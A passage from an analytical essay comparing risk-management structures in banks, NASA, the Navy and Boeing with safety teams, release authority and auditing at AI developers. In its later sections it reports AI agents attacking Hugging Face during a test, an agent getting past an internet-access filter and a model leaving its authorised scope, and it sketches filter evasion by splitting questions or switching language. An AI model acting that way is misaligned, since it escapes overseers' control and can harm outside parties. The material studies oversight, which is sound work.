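Alternatively, a bank may hire a risk officer because it already plans to expand in derivatives. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with bigger derivatives trading operations had stronger risk functions, which partly fits this explanation, but the link disappeared when they compared each bank with itself over time. Banks can also use derivatives to protect themselves, so larger holdings don't always mean larger losses. Nobody can tell from a bank's holdings what its traders were thinking, so I would treat licensing as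 a plausible explanation that still needs direct evidence.

### Having the post and having a say

The two groups of researchers contradict each other less than they seem to. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in an early draft of *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, reported that banks with strong risk functions traded fewer derivatives. By 2012 they had controlled more fully for bank size and found no significant link. They also measured something different from Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who studied what happened when a bank created the post of risk officer. By 2007 nearly all of Ellul and Yerramilli's banks had a risk officer, so their risk functions differed mostly in the officer's rank and pay and in the board's oversight.

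| Year | Banks with a risk officer or equivalent | Officer is an executive | Officer among the five best paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 40.0% | 28.9% | 11.1% |
| 2000 | 73.8% | 53.8% | 32.3% |
| 2005 | 91.5% | 63.4% | 29.6% |
| 2007 | 97.2% | 48.6% | 27.8% |
| 2009 | 100% | 64.5% | 43.5% |

Between 2005 and 2007, just before the financial crisis, more banks had a risk officer but fewer gave that officer executive rank. Some banks entered or left the sample in those years, so demotions may not explain all of the decline. Anyone who counted only job titles would have thought that risk management was getting stronger.

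Ellul and Yerramilli had considered from the start that banks might appoint risk managers only to satisfy regulators and leave the real power with the traders. They mention David Andrukonis, a risk manager at the mortgage company Freddie Mac, who tried to alert his superiors to the dangers of subprime loans but couldn't restrain them.

On Pernell's account, though, a powerful risk officer who tries to use every permitted dollar of risk could do more damage than a weak one. A bank needs a risk officer who can change decisions but gains nothing by taking the bank up to its risk limits.

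Later research hasn't settled the matter. Ellul (2015), in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, reviewed earlier studies and argued for a strong and independent risk function, though some of those studies were his own. In 2021 René Stulz and colleagues found that setting up a board risk committee did not, on average, reduce a bank's risk. They think a good committee helps a bank take the amount of risk that suits it, which may not be less, so they don't regard this result as a failure. That view is reasonable for a bank's owners but much less reassuring for anyone else who would suffer if the bank failed.

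### What carries over to AI developers

Nobody could repeat these studies on AI developers today. Ellul and Yerramilli had 16 years of daily share prices for dozens of banks, but only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and there are very few severe incidents to compare. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and another has a 2% chance. There is a 74% chance that neither will have one within ten years, and in that case their records would look the same even though one developer was twice as dangerous.

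Smaller incidents, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, happen more often and could substitute for bad trading days. But developers decide what to look for and, to a large extent, what to disclose. A company with good monitoring would find more incidents and could easily look worse than a careless one.

A bank's risk officer can also tell a trader that he is $40 million over his limit. An AI developer's head of safety has test results that show only the minimum a model can do, and there is no agreed way to turn them into a probability of harm. She has to rely on judgement, which a confident head of research can dispute, so her rank probably matters more than it would in a bank. The difference is smaller for rare disasters, because many banks had estimated their risks from past experience and neglected the unlikely events that ruined them in 2008.

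Bank risk officers can also draw on the authority of supervisors. US regulators require large banks to have a chief risk officer, and their examiners can demand records and order changes. A risk officer who is losing an argument can point out that the examiners will soon ask about it. Most safety staff at AI developers have no comparable support from outside the company.

Of the bank findings, the one about reporting to the board applies least well to AI developers. It is based on 13 banks and concerns outcomes for shareholders, whose interests directors are supposed to protect. Even so, bank boards encouraged risks that caused their shareholders large losses. An AI catastrophe would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company, so a board that thinks mainly of investors would have even less reason to listen to a head of safety. Access to directors may still help a head of safety,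 but how much depends on the directors' priorities.

The finding from banks that applies best to AI developers is that a risk officer can hold the post without having influence, because this problem doesn't depend on how well anyone can measure the risk. NASA's safety office had the same problem after Challenger as many banks' risk officers. Few AI developers have an executive risk officer, and a law could change that quickly. But such a law might achieve little, since all of these banks had the post by 2008, before the worst of the crisis.

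OpenAI's head of safety reports to a research executive, a position similar to that of the bank risk heads who used to report to the chief financial officer. She may have more influence than her reporting line suggests. Directors could find out by checking which of the last ten releases changed because she objected.

Licensing is a less certain finding, but it could be more dangerous at an AI developer than at a bank. A trader who relies too much on the risk department may lose money within months and learn from it, but a researcher who skips a check because they assume the safety team will do it may never discover that nobody did. Developers could look for this by counting the problems that research teams themselves report before and after a new safety appointment. If the number drops while the models are getting more capable, the appointment may have made people less careful.

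Developers should also worry that safety staff will come to treat the thresholds in a safety framework as targets, as can happen with a bank's risk limits, and aim to get each model just under them. Pay could make this worse. Ellul and Yerramilli left shares and options out of their measure of a risk officer's standing, because an officer with a lot of such pay might not want to restrain the traders. AI developers pay many of their senior people largely in shares. A head of safety whose savings depend on the company's valuation has much the same reason as the head of research to want the next launch, whoever she reports to.

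## Separate safety teams or safety staff inside research and product teams

Most safety staff at an AI developer will never report to the board or the chief executive. Their daily work depends much more on whether they sit with the people who build the models or in a separate department.

### What each placement costs

Suppose a research team plans to train its next model on a large collection of security code. An embedded tester hears about this in a meeting, before the team uses any computing time on it. She has worked with the training data, so she can point to the part that worries her, and the team can drop it the same day.

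A tester in a separate department might first read about the code two months later, in the documents that arrive with the finished model. She has to work out what happened from the research team's summary. If she thinks the code was a mistake, the company must retrain the model, which could cost millions of dollars, or add another filter. She is asking for a much bigger change than her embedded colleague would have, and she knows less about what happened. The research lead can probably find a detail she got wrong, and after a few such meetings people stop reading her reports.

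But the embedded tester has also become less independent during those two months. Teammates and managers who want the launch put pressure on her, and because she helped choose the data, a bad test result would partly be her own failure. She may also sincerely believe the model is safe because she watched careful people build it.

Embedding therefore makes staff more likely to notice a problem but less likely to push for a fix. Suppose embedded staff notice 80% of serious flaws and push to fix half of those, while a separate team notices 50% and pushes to fix 80% of those. In both cases, staff push to fix 40% of the flaws. These numbers are invented, but they show why neither arrangement is better in general. A company can improve either one by working on the step it is weaker at. Separate staff need to see training plans early, and embedded staff need protection when they object, which BP's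 engineers at Texas City lacked. OpenAI's stated reasons for merging safety with research covered only noticing problems early.

### Three risk departments

In *Managing Risks*, Kaplan and Mikes (2012) describe three quite different risk departments they found during ten years of research. All three dealt with "strategy risks", which a company accepts to gain something, as a bank does when it lends. For risks that bring no benefit, such as bribery, Kaplan and Mikes recommend ordinary rules and internal audit.

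The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) manages uncrewed space missions for NASA. Its risk staff used to concentrate on quality checklists. In 1999 JPL lost two Mars spacecraft, one because engineers had used feet and pounds instead of the metric units NASA required. JPL then hired Gentry Lee, a veteran aerospace engineer, to change how it handled risk.

Under the new system, a review board of independent technical experts challenged each project's design and its plans for what might go wrong. One member said they "tear each other apart" in these meetings. The board also decided how much spare money and time each component needed. A simple extension of an earlier mission might need a reserve of 10% to 20%, and a component that had never worked even on Earth might need 50% to 75%. JPL postponed or cancelled projects that couldn't meet their reserve requirements. This arrangement suits risks that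 are very technical but change slowly. The laws of physics stay the same throughout a project, so the board had to meet only once or twice a year.

Hydro One, a Canadian electricity company, had stable technology, but small decisions in different departments could add up to a danger nobody saw. No group of specialists could know enough about every department to judge its risks. So the chief risk officer, John Fraser, ran dozens of workshops a year. Employees of all ranks rated risks from 1 to 5 by anonymous vote, argued about the ratings and chose someone to deal with each major risk. The company favoured investments that reduced a lot of risk for their cost, which gave managers a reason to reveal problems they would otherwise have played down.

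In 2007, JPMorgan's private bank, which manages clients' investments, embedded its risk managers with its portfolio managers. A single deal can change a bank's risks, so an annual review would have come far too late. The risk managers reported both to the business's executives and to a central risk department. One of them, Gregoriy Zhikarev, said a portfolio manager would bring him three trades that all added to the same type of risk. Nine times out of ten the portfolio manager hadn't intended that, and the two of them would redesign the trades.

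Kaplan and Mikes say the main danger of embedding risk managers is that they "go native" and start helping to make deals instead of questioning them. They make the senior risk officer, and ultimately the chief executive, responsible for preventing this. That isn't much protection, because a chief executive who wants a deal may be happy to have one fewer person questioning it.

### How good the evidence is

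Mikes and Kaplan later turned these comparisons into a contingency theory of risk management, first in a working paper, *Towards a Contingency Theory of Enterprise Risk Management* (2013), and then in a peer-reviewed article. Drawing on more than 250 interviews with senior risk officers, they argued that a structure also has to fit the type of risk, so one company may need several arrangements at once. In *When One Size Doesn't Fit All*, Mikes and Kaplan (2015) argue that earlier research on whether risk management works gave inconsistent results because researchers didn't specify closely enough how companies used it.

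They did not test whether companies with a better fit had better results, and left that to later researchers. In this respect their evidence is weaker than that from the study of 224 Danish firms, which at least compared profits.

The choice of cases is another problem. Kaplan and Mikes (2016), in *Risk Management*, discuss seven organisations, including the original three, and say they looked for risk systems that had lasted at least five years and had the support of top management. This method would miss any review boards that had failed at other laboratories. Kaplan and Mikes also acknowledge that academic research has yet to confirm whether risk management adds value.

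Their categories overlap. In 2012 they called JPL's reviewers "independent experts". Four years later they listed JPL's risk function as a "business partner" and used "independent" for Hydro One's workshop team. JPL's reviewers were both, because they knew as much as the engineers but weren't on the project team. An AI developer that wants a good separate safety team should aim for the same combination of expertise and independence. This is hard to find because people who know enough to challenge a research team can usually get a job in one.

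Companies in the same industry don't always have the same arrangement either. *Enterprise risk management in action* (Mikes, 2005) found different approaches at two financial firms and explained them partly by pressures specific to each firm. So a developer can't determine the right structure from its industry alone.

*The Triumph of the Humble Chief Risk Officer* (Mikes, 2014) looks more closely at a Canadian power company that it calls Electroworks. This may well be Hydro One, so it shouldn't count as an additional case. Four consulting firms had each charged about a quarter of a million dollars for a report, after which "nothing happened". The head of internal audit then took on the work with a team of two. Towards the end of the study, the company moved him further from the chief executive, but his influence stayed the same. Much of that influence probably came from the company's budget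 process, in which engineers had to show how much risk each proposal would remove per dollar.

Despite their differences, all seven organisations had staff who identified risks face to face and had the support of top management. Kaplan and Mikes consider universal prescriptions dubious at best, but they would presumably not advise any company to do without either of these.

### Three kinds of AI developer

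Kaplan and Mikes didn't study AI developers, so applying their findings to these companies is an inference. The choice between separate and embedded safety staff seems to depend most on how fast the risk changes, how technical it is, and how many people the company can spare.

At a **large research-led laboratory**, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, a model can gain new abilities within weeks, and measuring them takes an expert. The work resembles JPMorgan's in pace and JPL's in technical difficulty. With hundreds of researchers, the laboratory has enough people for both embedded staff who follow a model through training and a separate expert group that reviews it before release. It could also copy JPL's reserves by having the reviewers require extra testing time before they set a launch date, perhaps 10% for a minor update and 50% for a model trained with a new method. The schedule would then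 already include the extra week that the tester needs nine days before launch.

A **conglomerate with many products**, such as Google or Microsoft, may put one model into a search engine, office software and a phone assistant. An assistant that reads email may be harmless until another team lets it make payments. This resembles Hydro One's problem, so a small central team that runs workshops for product groups to share information could help a lot. But workshops can't establish whether the underlying model could help someone make a pathogen. If none of the participants know, an anonymous vote only averages their guesses, so the company still needs experts to test the model itself.

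A **small developer** may have only one person to spare for safety. That person may as well work alongside the engineers, because a separate department of one would be distant from their work and still too small to run its own tests. At Electroworks, the head of audit also handled enterprise risk management (ERM). He wore a baseball cap marked "Internal Audit" or "ERM" to show which job he was doing, and he kept separate records for each. This made his conflict of interest visible but didn't remove it. A small developer would do better to hire an outsider to judge the finished model, even if only for a few weeks a year.

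*Designing AI Governance Structures* (Spink and Davis, 2025) advises organisations that use AI. It finds that smaller organisations favour central control, while larger ones combine central oversight with local staff. It also suggests that many organisations should begin with a dedicated AI body and later move its work into ordinary departments. A company that buys a chatbot might reasonably make that move as its staff gain experience. The move is riskier for a frontier developer, because each new model may be more dangerous than the ones its staff have learned to handle.

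One survey they cite, which applies to developers of any size, found that 77% of organisations rated themselves capable of designing and building responsible AI, but only 25% had clearly assigned the roles.

### Where mixed designs fail

Dual reporting gives an embedded employee two managers, usually one in the team and one in a central safety department. This works well when the managers agree, but when they disagree, the employee will tend to side with whoever decides her pay and sees her every day. Wells Fargo's fake-accounts scandal happened in a division whose risk officer reported to two managers in this way.

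JPMorgan is Kaplan and Mikes's example of successful dual reporting, but outside its private bank it had a similar failure, one of the best known involving a "dotted line", or secondary reporting line. In 2012 its Chief Investment Office lost more than $6 billion on credit derivatives. The office's finance chief had a dotted line to the bank's chief financial officer, but people in the office still failed to take the problem to senior managers and the board. A bank executive said afterwards that a new chief risk officer would oversee all functions and that a stronger risk committee would include outside experts, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. Anyone who proposes dual reporting should therefore say which manager decides when the two disagree.

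Another design keeps safety staff in the team but lets a central department set their pay and promotion. Boeing tried something close to this in 2021 and 2022, when it began moving the employees who check aircraft on behalf of the FAA under different managers. An expert panel, drawing on more than 250 interviews and seven surveys, warned the FAA that managers could still retaliate through pay. ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* reports that Boeing hadn't fully carried out the changes and that some employees said they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns. CNN's *Aviation safety panel finds Boeing culture included safety ‘gaps,’ fear of retaliation* (2024) reports that others said managers had treated them differently or reassigned them.

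Boeing says it strictly prohibits retaliation, and interviews can't prove why someone missed a raise. But employees may keep quiet if they believe, even wrongly, that objecting will cost them money. Boeing's reform was also incomplete, so it doesn't show how well full protection would work.

Even full protection would leave gaps at an AI developer. A safety director on another floor can't see how well an embedded tester works, so he will probably ask her team lead, who then influences her pay. The team also decides which meetings she hears about and how quickly someone answers her questions. If the most prestigious jobs are in research, a tester who hopes to move there has a reason not to annoy her future colleagues. The company could reduce some of these problems by having other safety staff assess her written work and by offering a path to senior jobs in safety.

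Rotation moves safety staff before they become too loyal to one team. For the same reason, US law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years. AI developers would have to move people much sooner, because most of their teams have existed for less than five years. But if a tester needs four months to learn a team's tools and moves every year, she spends a third of her time learning. Moving every two years would halve that share, but it would also give her twice as long to become loyal to the team. Rotation also achieves little if every team she joins reports to the same head of research, or if her next job is in the team she has just assessed.

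Some banks have one group of risk managers embedded in the business and a separate, independent group. The chief risk officer of one retail bank told Kaplan and Mikes about inheriting a department that was "so independent as to be totally irrelevant", because it wrote criticisms after the event. That bank and others kept a central group for oversight and added experienced people inside the business.

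Having both groups helps only if each can find problems for itself. In the earlier example, the embedded staff and the separate team each dealt with 40% of serious flaws. If they work independently, together they deal with 64%, because each misses 60% and both miss only 60% of 60%, or 36%. The real figure would be lower, because some flaws are hard for everyone to see. But suppose the separate team sees only what the embedded staff pass on. If the embedded staff notice 80% of flaws and report half of those, and the separate team pursues 80% of those reports, only 32% of flaws are dealt with, fewer than either group managed alone. A developer that adds a central safety team without giving it its own access to models and training records could therefore make matters worse.

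### Designing safeguards and judging them

The choice is easier if a company makes it for each task instead of once for the whole safety function. An engineer who designs a filter for dangerous biology questions needs to know the model well, try dozens of versions of the filter and get quick answers from the people who trained the model. Being friends with those people is mostly an advantage, and someone else can still catch the engineer's mistakes.

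Judging whether the filter is good enough is different, because a mistake at this stage may reach the public. Suppose the designer built the filter from 10,000 sample questions and finds that it blocks 99% of a further 1,000 from the same source. She could honestly report success. But a reviewer who had no part in the work might get an answer by splitting one dangerous question into six harmless-looking ones, or by asking it in Welsh. Even a careful designer can miss such attacks, because people tend to test for the ones they had in mind when they built the defence.

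The same reasoning suggests a rough division of other safety work, though no study has tested it at an AI developer:

| Work | Placement | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing training data and methods | Embedded | Changes are cheap only at the start |
| Building filters and monitoring | Embedded | Builders need detailed knowledge and quick feedback |
| Exploring a model's abilities during training | Embedded, with results open to the separate team | New abilities may appear between formal tests |
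| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Separate | A low score allows the launch to go ahead |
| Judging whether safeguards suffice | Separate | Builders tend to overlook attacks they didn't plan for |

Goldman Sachs separated tasks in a similar way. Its traders chose what to buy, but its financial controllers had the final say on what the holdings were worth. The controllers needed to understand the trades and worked closely with the traders, but they didn't have to sit on the trading desk or share its targets.

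Helping with a design and assessing it are harder to keep separate in practice. Zhikarev redesigned trades with the portfolio managers, which was probably his most useful work that week, but it meant he would later assess trades he had helped design. A safety reviewer who finds a hole in a filter will often know how to close it, and it would be silly to forbid her from saying how. The company should then ask someone else to judge the repaired filter.

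## Who can stop a release, and who checks them

A reviewer who finds a flaw in a safety filter achieves little unless somebody can delay the model's release until the flaw is fixed. Most safety frameworks give that power to senior executives, who are also responsible for the company's growth. The board can usually overrule them, but only if it hears about the problem in time.

### From a test result to a decision

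The tester from the earlier example finds, nine days before a launch, that the new model completes most of a network intrusion. At OpenAI, her result would go into a report on the model's abilities. Under the company's April 2025 framework, the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of employees appointed by the leadership, reads this report and another on safeguards. It can recommend a release, more tests or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone he chooses, then decides, and the group can't delay the decision by withholding its advice. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so some of these steps may change.

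The board has been at the top of this hierarchy since the first version of the framework, which *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol* describes. OpenAI set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 to advise the full board, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI establishes safety committee as new artificial intelligence model begins training* (2024). Sam Altman, the chief executive, was one of its first members. He left the committee that September, and it gained the authority to delay a release. Since OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, the committee has belonged to the nonprofit foundation that controls the company, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, has no seat on the company's own board. OpenAI also made 20 concessions to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The most important, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), is that directors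 may consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security.

People with no duty to investors have the formal power to stop an OpenAI release. But like other part-time directors, they rely mostly on the leadership for information. The tester's result fell just short of the threshold, so they might see it only as one line in a summary of a model that passed.

Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer a share in the release decision. Under the 2025 version of its framework, staff wrote up the model's abilities and safeguards and collected comments. The officer and the chief executive then decided together. Before going ahead, they sent the decision and the reports to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. Employees could report breaches of the framework anonymously, and the officer had to tell the board about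 serious ones. In principle, the officer could hold up a release by refusing to agree, a power that no member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has.

Google DeepMind requires a governance body, such as one of its two safety councils, to approve the written case for a model's safety before general release if the model reaches one of the company's thresholds.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic (2025 version) | Google DeepMind |
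|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Testers and safeguard builders | Testers and safeguard builders | Testers and safeguard builders |
| Who recommends | Safety Advisory Group | No separate panel; staff and outsiders comment | Authors of the safety case |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | A governance council |
| Who can overrule | The board and its safety committee | The board | Not specified |
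| What reaches the board | Reports that the committee asks for or receives | The decision and the reports, before release | Not specified |

In 2023 Anthropic promised to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026 it replaced its framework with version 3.0, which relies on regular risk reports and published safety plans. The company will no longer pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026). Since April 2025 OpenAI has had a related clause that lets it relax its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. Goldman and Kahn (2025) cover this change and the criticism of it in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

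A serious argument for such clauses is that a careful company that stops alone leaves the frontier to careless ones. But if three developers are within a few months of each other, none has a significant lead, so a promise to stop only with such a lead binds none of them. The clauses also give the chief executive a stronger say. Safety staff can judge whether a safeguard works, but the chief executive will usually claim to know more than the Responsible Scaling Officer about how far ahead the company is and what a rival will do next.

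All these procedures are built mainly around releases, but some of the worst events of 2026 happened before a release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways while employees used it internally. The existing pre-release tests had missed these failures, and OpenAI cut off access to the model. The authority to stop a release therefore has to extend to training runs, tests and internal use. It also has to belong to someone who can respond at any hour when an agent starts behaving strangely, which a board committee can't do.

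### The US Navy's submarine safety programme

The US Navy has divided a similar decision among three parties for decades. Its nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people aboard. The boat had about 3,000 brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last stay in the shipyard, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on the understanding that the tests must not delay the boat, and found that 14% were substandard. Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan, who described this to Congress in 2003, said that more than 400 joints on the whole boat might have been substandard. The Navy believes at least one joint gave way and flooded the engine room.

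Within the year the Navy set up the submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson describes how it splits authority. A programme manager is responsible for a submarine's cost, schedule and performance. A technical authority, of the kind later recommended to NASA, decides which designs, materials and repairs are acceptable. A safety and quality office checks that everyone followed the rules and that the evidence exists. The manager may choose the cheapest acceptable option but can't decide what is acceptable.

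Suppose a shipyard finds, a month before sea trials, that a valve is slightly weaker than the specification requires. The manager can buy a new valve or ask the technical authority to accept this one. If its engineers accept the valve, they record their reasons. Otherwise, the boat waits. Either way, before the Navy certifies the boat, the safety office looks for what the Navy calls objective quality evidence on design, materials, fabrication and testing. This means facts from observation, measurement or tests that somebody else can verify, so an experienced engineer's confidence doesn't count.

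Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, or about one every three years. Since then it has lost only Scorpion, in 1968, which it hadn't certified under the programme. At the old rate it would have lost about 20. Better designs and a smaller fleet must explain part of the improvement, but the record is still far better than those of NASA, BP or Boeing after their reorganisations. In 2005 the submarine San Francisco hit an underwater mountain at high speed. One sailor died, but the crew surfaced the boat and sailed it back to port.

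AI developers meet few of the conditions that make the programme workable. The programme covers only what keeps the sea out and lets a flooded boat recover, while other parts of the Navy look after the reactor and the weapons. A valve also either holds at a given pressure or leaks, whereas a low score on a test for dangerous abilities may mean that the tester didn't try hard enough. The technical authority has engineers who can spend whole careers on submarines. And although the Navy was in a hurry during the Cold War, it couldn't lose customers to a competitor by delaying a boat.

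The Navy has also had to strengthen the programme. In 1985, 22 years after the Thresher disaster, it created an independent safety and quality office to make compliance stricter, and the office's audits soon found discrepancies. Staff still attend regular training that recalls the disaster, and headquarters and field organisations audit each other. Yet from 1985 to 2017, a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma falsified strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. Audits over those three decades relied on the metallurgist's own paperwork, and a colleague at the foundry noticed the falsification.

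A developer could adopt this split without adopting the rest of the Navy's system. The executive who runs the launch would set the date and the features, but could choose only among versions of the model that a technical authority had accepted. A small separate office would check that the testers ran the tests they reported. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic divides the work this way. At OpenAI, the chief executive can accept a risk that the Safety Advisory Group advises against, as if a Navy programme manager could approve the valve himself. Anthropic's officer has both approved models and overseen the framework, two jobs that the Navy keeps apart.

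The list of risks would also have to stay short, because an authority that had to approve things like the model's tone would soon be granting exceptions routinely. A developer might start with stolen weights, help with biological weapons and agents that leave their authorised environment.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's actions in August suggest that its safety teams kept some influence after the July merger with research. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. NPR (2026) reported that month that the company was slowing development to strengthen its safety protections.

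OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models after an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet access on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report on 28 September that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Shelving a finished model is expensive, particularly for a company preparing to sell shares.

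These decisions are evidence against the crudest fear about the merger, but they don't show that it works. By August OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, senators and journalists were asking questions, and almost any management would have wanted to be seen slowing down. Anthropic, which has a different structure, also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer after its own incidents. If two structures lead to the same behaviour under the same pressure, that behaviour is weak evidence about the merits of either.

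Outsiders also don't know who asked for the pauses. Glaese's staff may have insisted on them, in which case being close to research may have helped, but it may instead have been the lawyers or Altman. A better test would be a case in which safety staff objected before anything had gone wrong in public, and the company gave up a launch as a result. GPT-6.1 Astra comes closest, since the failures turned up in internal tests, but the company already had the summer's incidents in mind.

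The incidents at OpenAI are weak evidence against its new structure. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested these claims. The Hugging Face attack also came too soon after the merger for the new structure to have caused it, so if any structure is to blame, it is the previous one.

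### The dismissals

In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, amid a dispute over whether people could still monitor the company's newest models. Developers watch for misbehaviour partly by reading a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers. The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new design that might make this harder. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that monitoring could grow more difficult, but for reasons unrelated to the design, and that strengthening monitoring was a core research goal (Fortune, 2026).

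OpenAI's research leaders said that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns. The researchers deny leaking to The Information or dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's inbox. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she had twice asked it to remove the access, and that when she opened a sensitive email by mistake, she reported it immediately. According to Financial Express, the three wrote that Korbak believed he was following company norms when he spoke to the outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had kept his managers informed and had support from executives and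 board members.

Outsiders can't judge between these accounts because OpenAI hasn't published its evidence. If the company is right, it dismissed people for mishandling information, which it could have done wherever they worked in the company. If the researchers are right, Balesni lost his job even though he had contact with the board, which advocates of independence usually ask for. A separate safety department might have protected him better, but its head would still have worked for the same chief executive.

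On the researchers' account, the most obvious fault was that nobody had written down what they could tell outside evaluators. According to the letter, the investigation was unprecedented and the company was making up its procedures as it went along. Any developer can write such rules without moving any staff. Even if every dismissal was justified, colleagues who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably say less to the next evaluator, and OpenAI has since invited in four groups of evaluators.

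### Auditors who report to the board

An internal auditor could have found out much of what outsiders want to know about these events, such as who asked for the pauses and whether the rules on outside contacts were clear. Gomez and colleagues set out four choices for a developer creating an internal audit unit: what the unit examines, who staffs it, how often it reports and what it may see.

Auditors could examine the models, the systems around them or the governance of the whole company. In a model audit, they might check whether a test for dangerous abilities measures what it is supposed to. This gives the most direct evidence about danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can delay a release and goes out of date as soon as someone finds a new jailbreak. A systems audit covers areas such as access to the weights, logging and incident response, and ordinary security auditors already have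 most of the skills for it. In a governance audit, auditors check who made a decision, what they had read and whether an objection reached the right person. Gomez and colleagues rate governance audits as the cheapest, least disruptive and slowest to go out of date.

A new unit should probably start with governance, since developers can do it now, but governance alone isn't enough. In the tester's case, a governance auditor would find a signed report, a recommendation and a decision, all in the right order. Only someone who understood the model would notice that the head of research had refused the extra week of testing and that the score was therefore too low.

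Gomez and colleagues see advantages in staffing the audit unit with a permanent chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. The permanent auditor can see secrets that the company wouldn't show to outsiders, and the specialists add skills and some independence. A fully outsourced unit would be more independent but would give outsiders access to more of the company's secrets.

They cite an estimate that developers put out a major release about every 110 days. An annual audit would then cover three releases, the first of them many months old. They suggest auditing some subjects more often than others, so auditors might review board oversight once a year but monitoring every quarter. To protect secrets, auditors could read the most sensitive material in a closed room or have access for a limited time.

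No AI developer has tried any of this, and the paper only analyses the options. The main doubt is whether the auditor would be independent, because an auditor who hopes to stay at the company depends on it almost as much as the tester does. Reporting to the board removes one source of pressure, but only if the board, not the chief executive, controls the auditor's pay and dismissal.

### Auditors from outside

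*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outside experts use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims. Auditors would examine the whole organisation, not just its models, because a model can do harm before release and a good test helps little if managers ignore the result. An audit's conclusions would expire when the facts behind them changed.

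Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. Level 1 is the best current practice, in which auditors mostly examine a particular system and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1 for all frontier developers and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. At Level 4, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at Level 3 or 4.

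This scale is useful because "independently audited" can describe very different checks. When a developer says that outsiders have checked its model, a reader can ask whether they could have detected a lie by the developer, which outsiders at Level 1 often couldn't.

To keep auditors honest, Brundage and colleagues want them to disclose their financial ties. They also want standard contracts so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, a waiting period for anyone moving between auditing and the industry, and a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accountants in the United States. Several contributors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which already assess developers and would benefit from more demand for audits. That is a reason to check their estimate of the need for audits, though their criticism of present practice also reflects poorly on their own employers.

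Companies can influence an assessor without paying it. METR takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An assessor that relies on invitations may worry about losing the next one.

So far METR has been willing to disagree in public. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) wrote that the section on automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it used a staff survey with too few respondents and overly coarse questions. For an earlier pilot, Anthropic had shown METR internal documents and let it interview key employees. These reviews are good evidence that an outsider can find weak reasoning in a company's safety case, but weaker evidence that the finding changes what the company does next.

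### Assessors with a desk in the building

Developers used to send their models to outside groups for testing. In November 2025, OpenAI described giving such groups early versions of its models, sometimes without safeguards and sometimes with access to the chain of thought. The Hugging Face attack showed the limits of this testing, since outsiders with only the model couldn't have seen how hundreds of agents behaved on the company's own systems.

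In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and Altman spoke of "employee-like access". In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that METR is the only group at the highest of three tiers. Groups at the lowest tier do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The comparison is too generous, because a bank can't choose its examiners or send them home.

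OpenAI announced its own assessors on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will review OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will help monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi writes that Goodfire's job looks like contract work.

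| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved |
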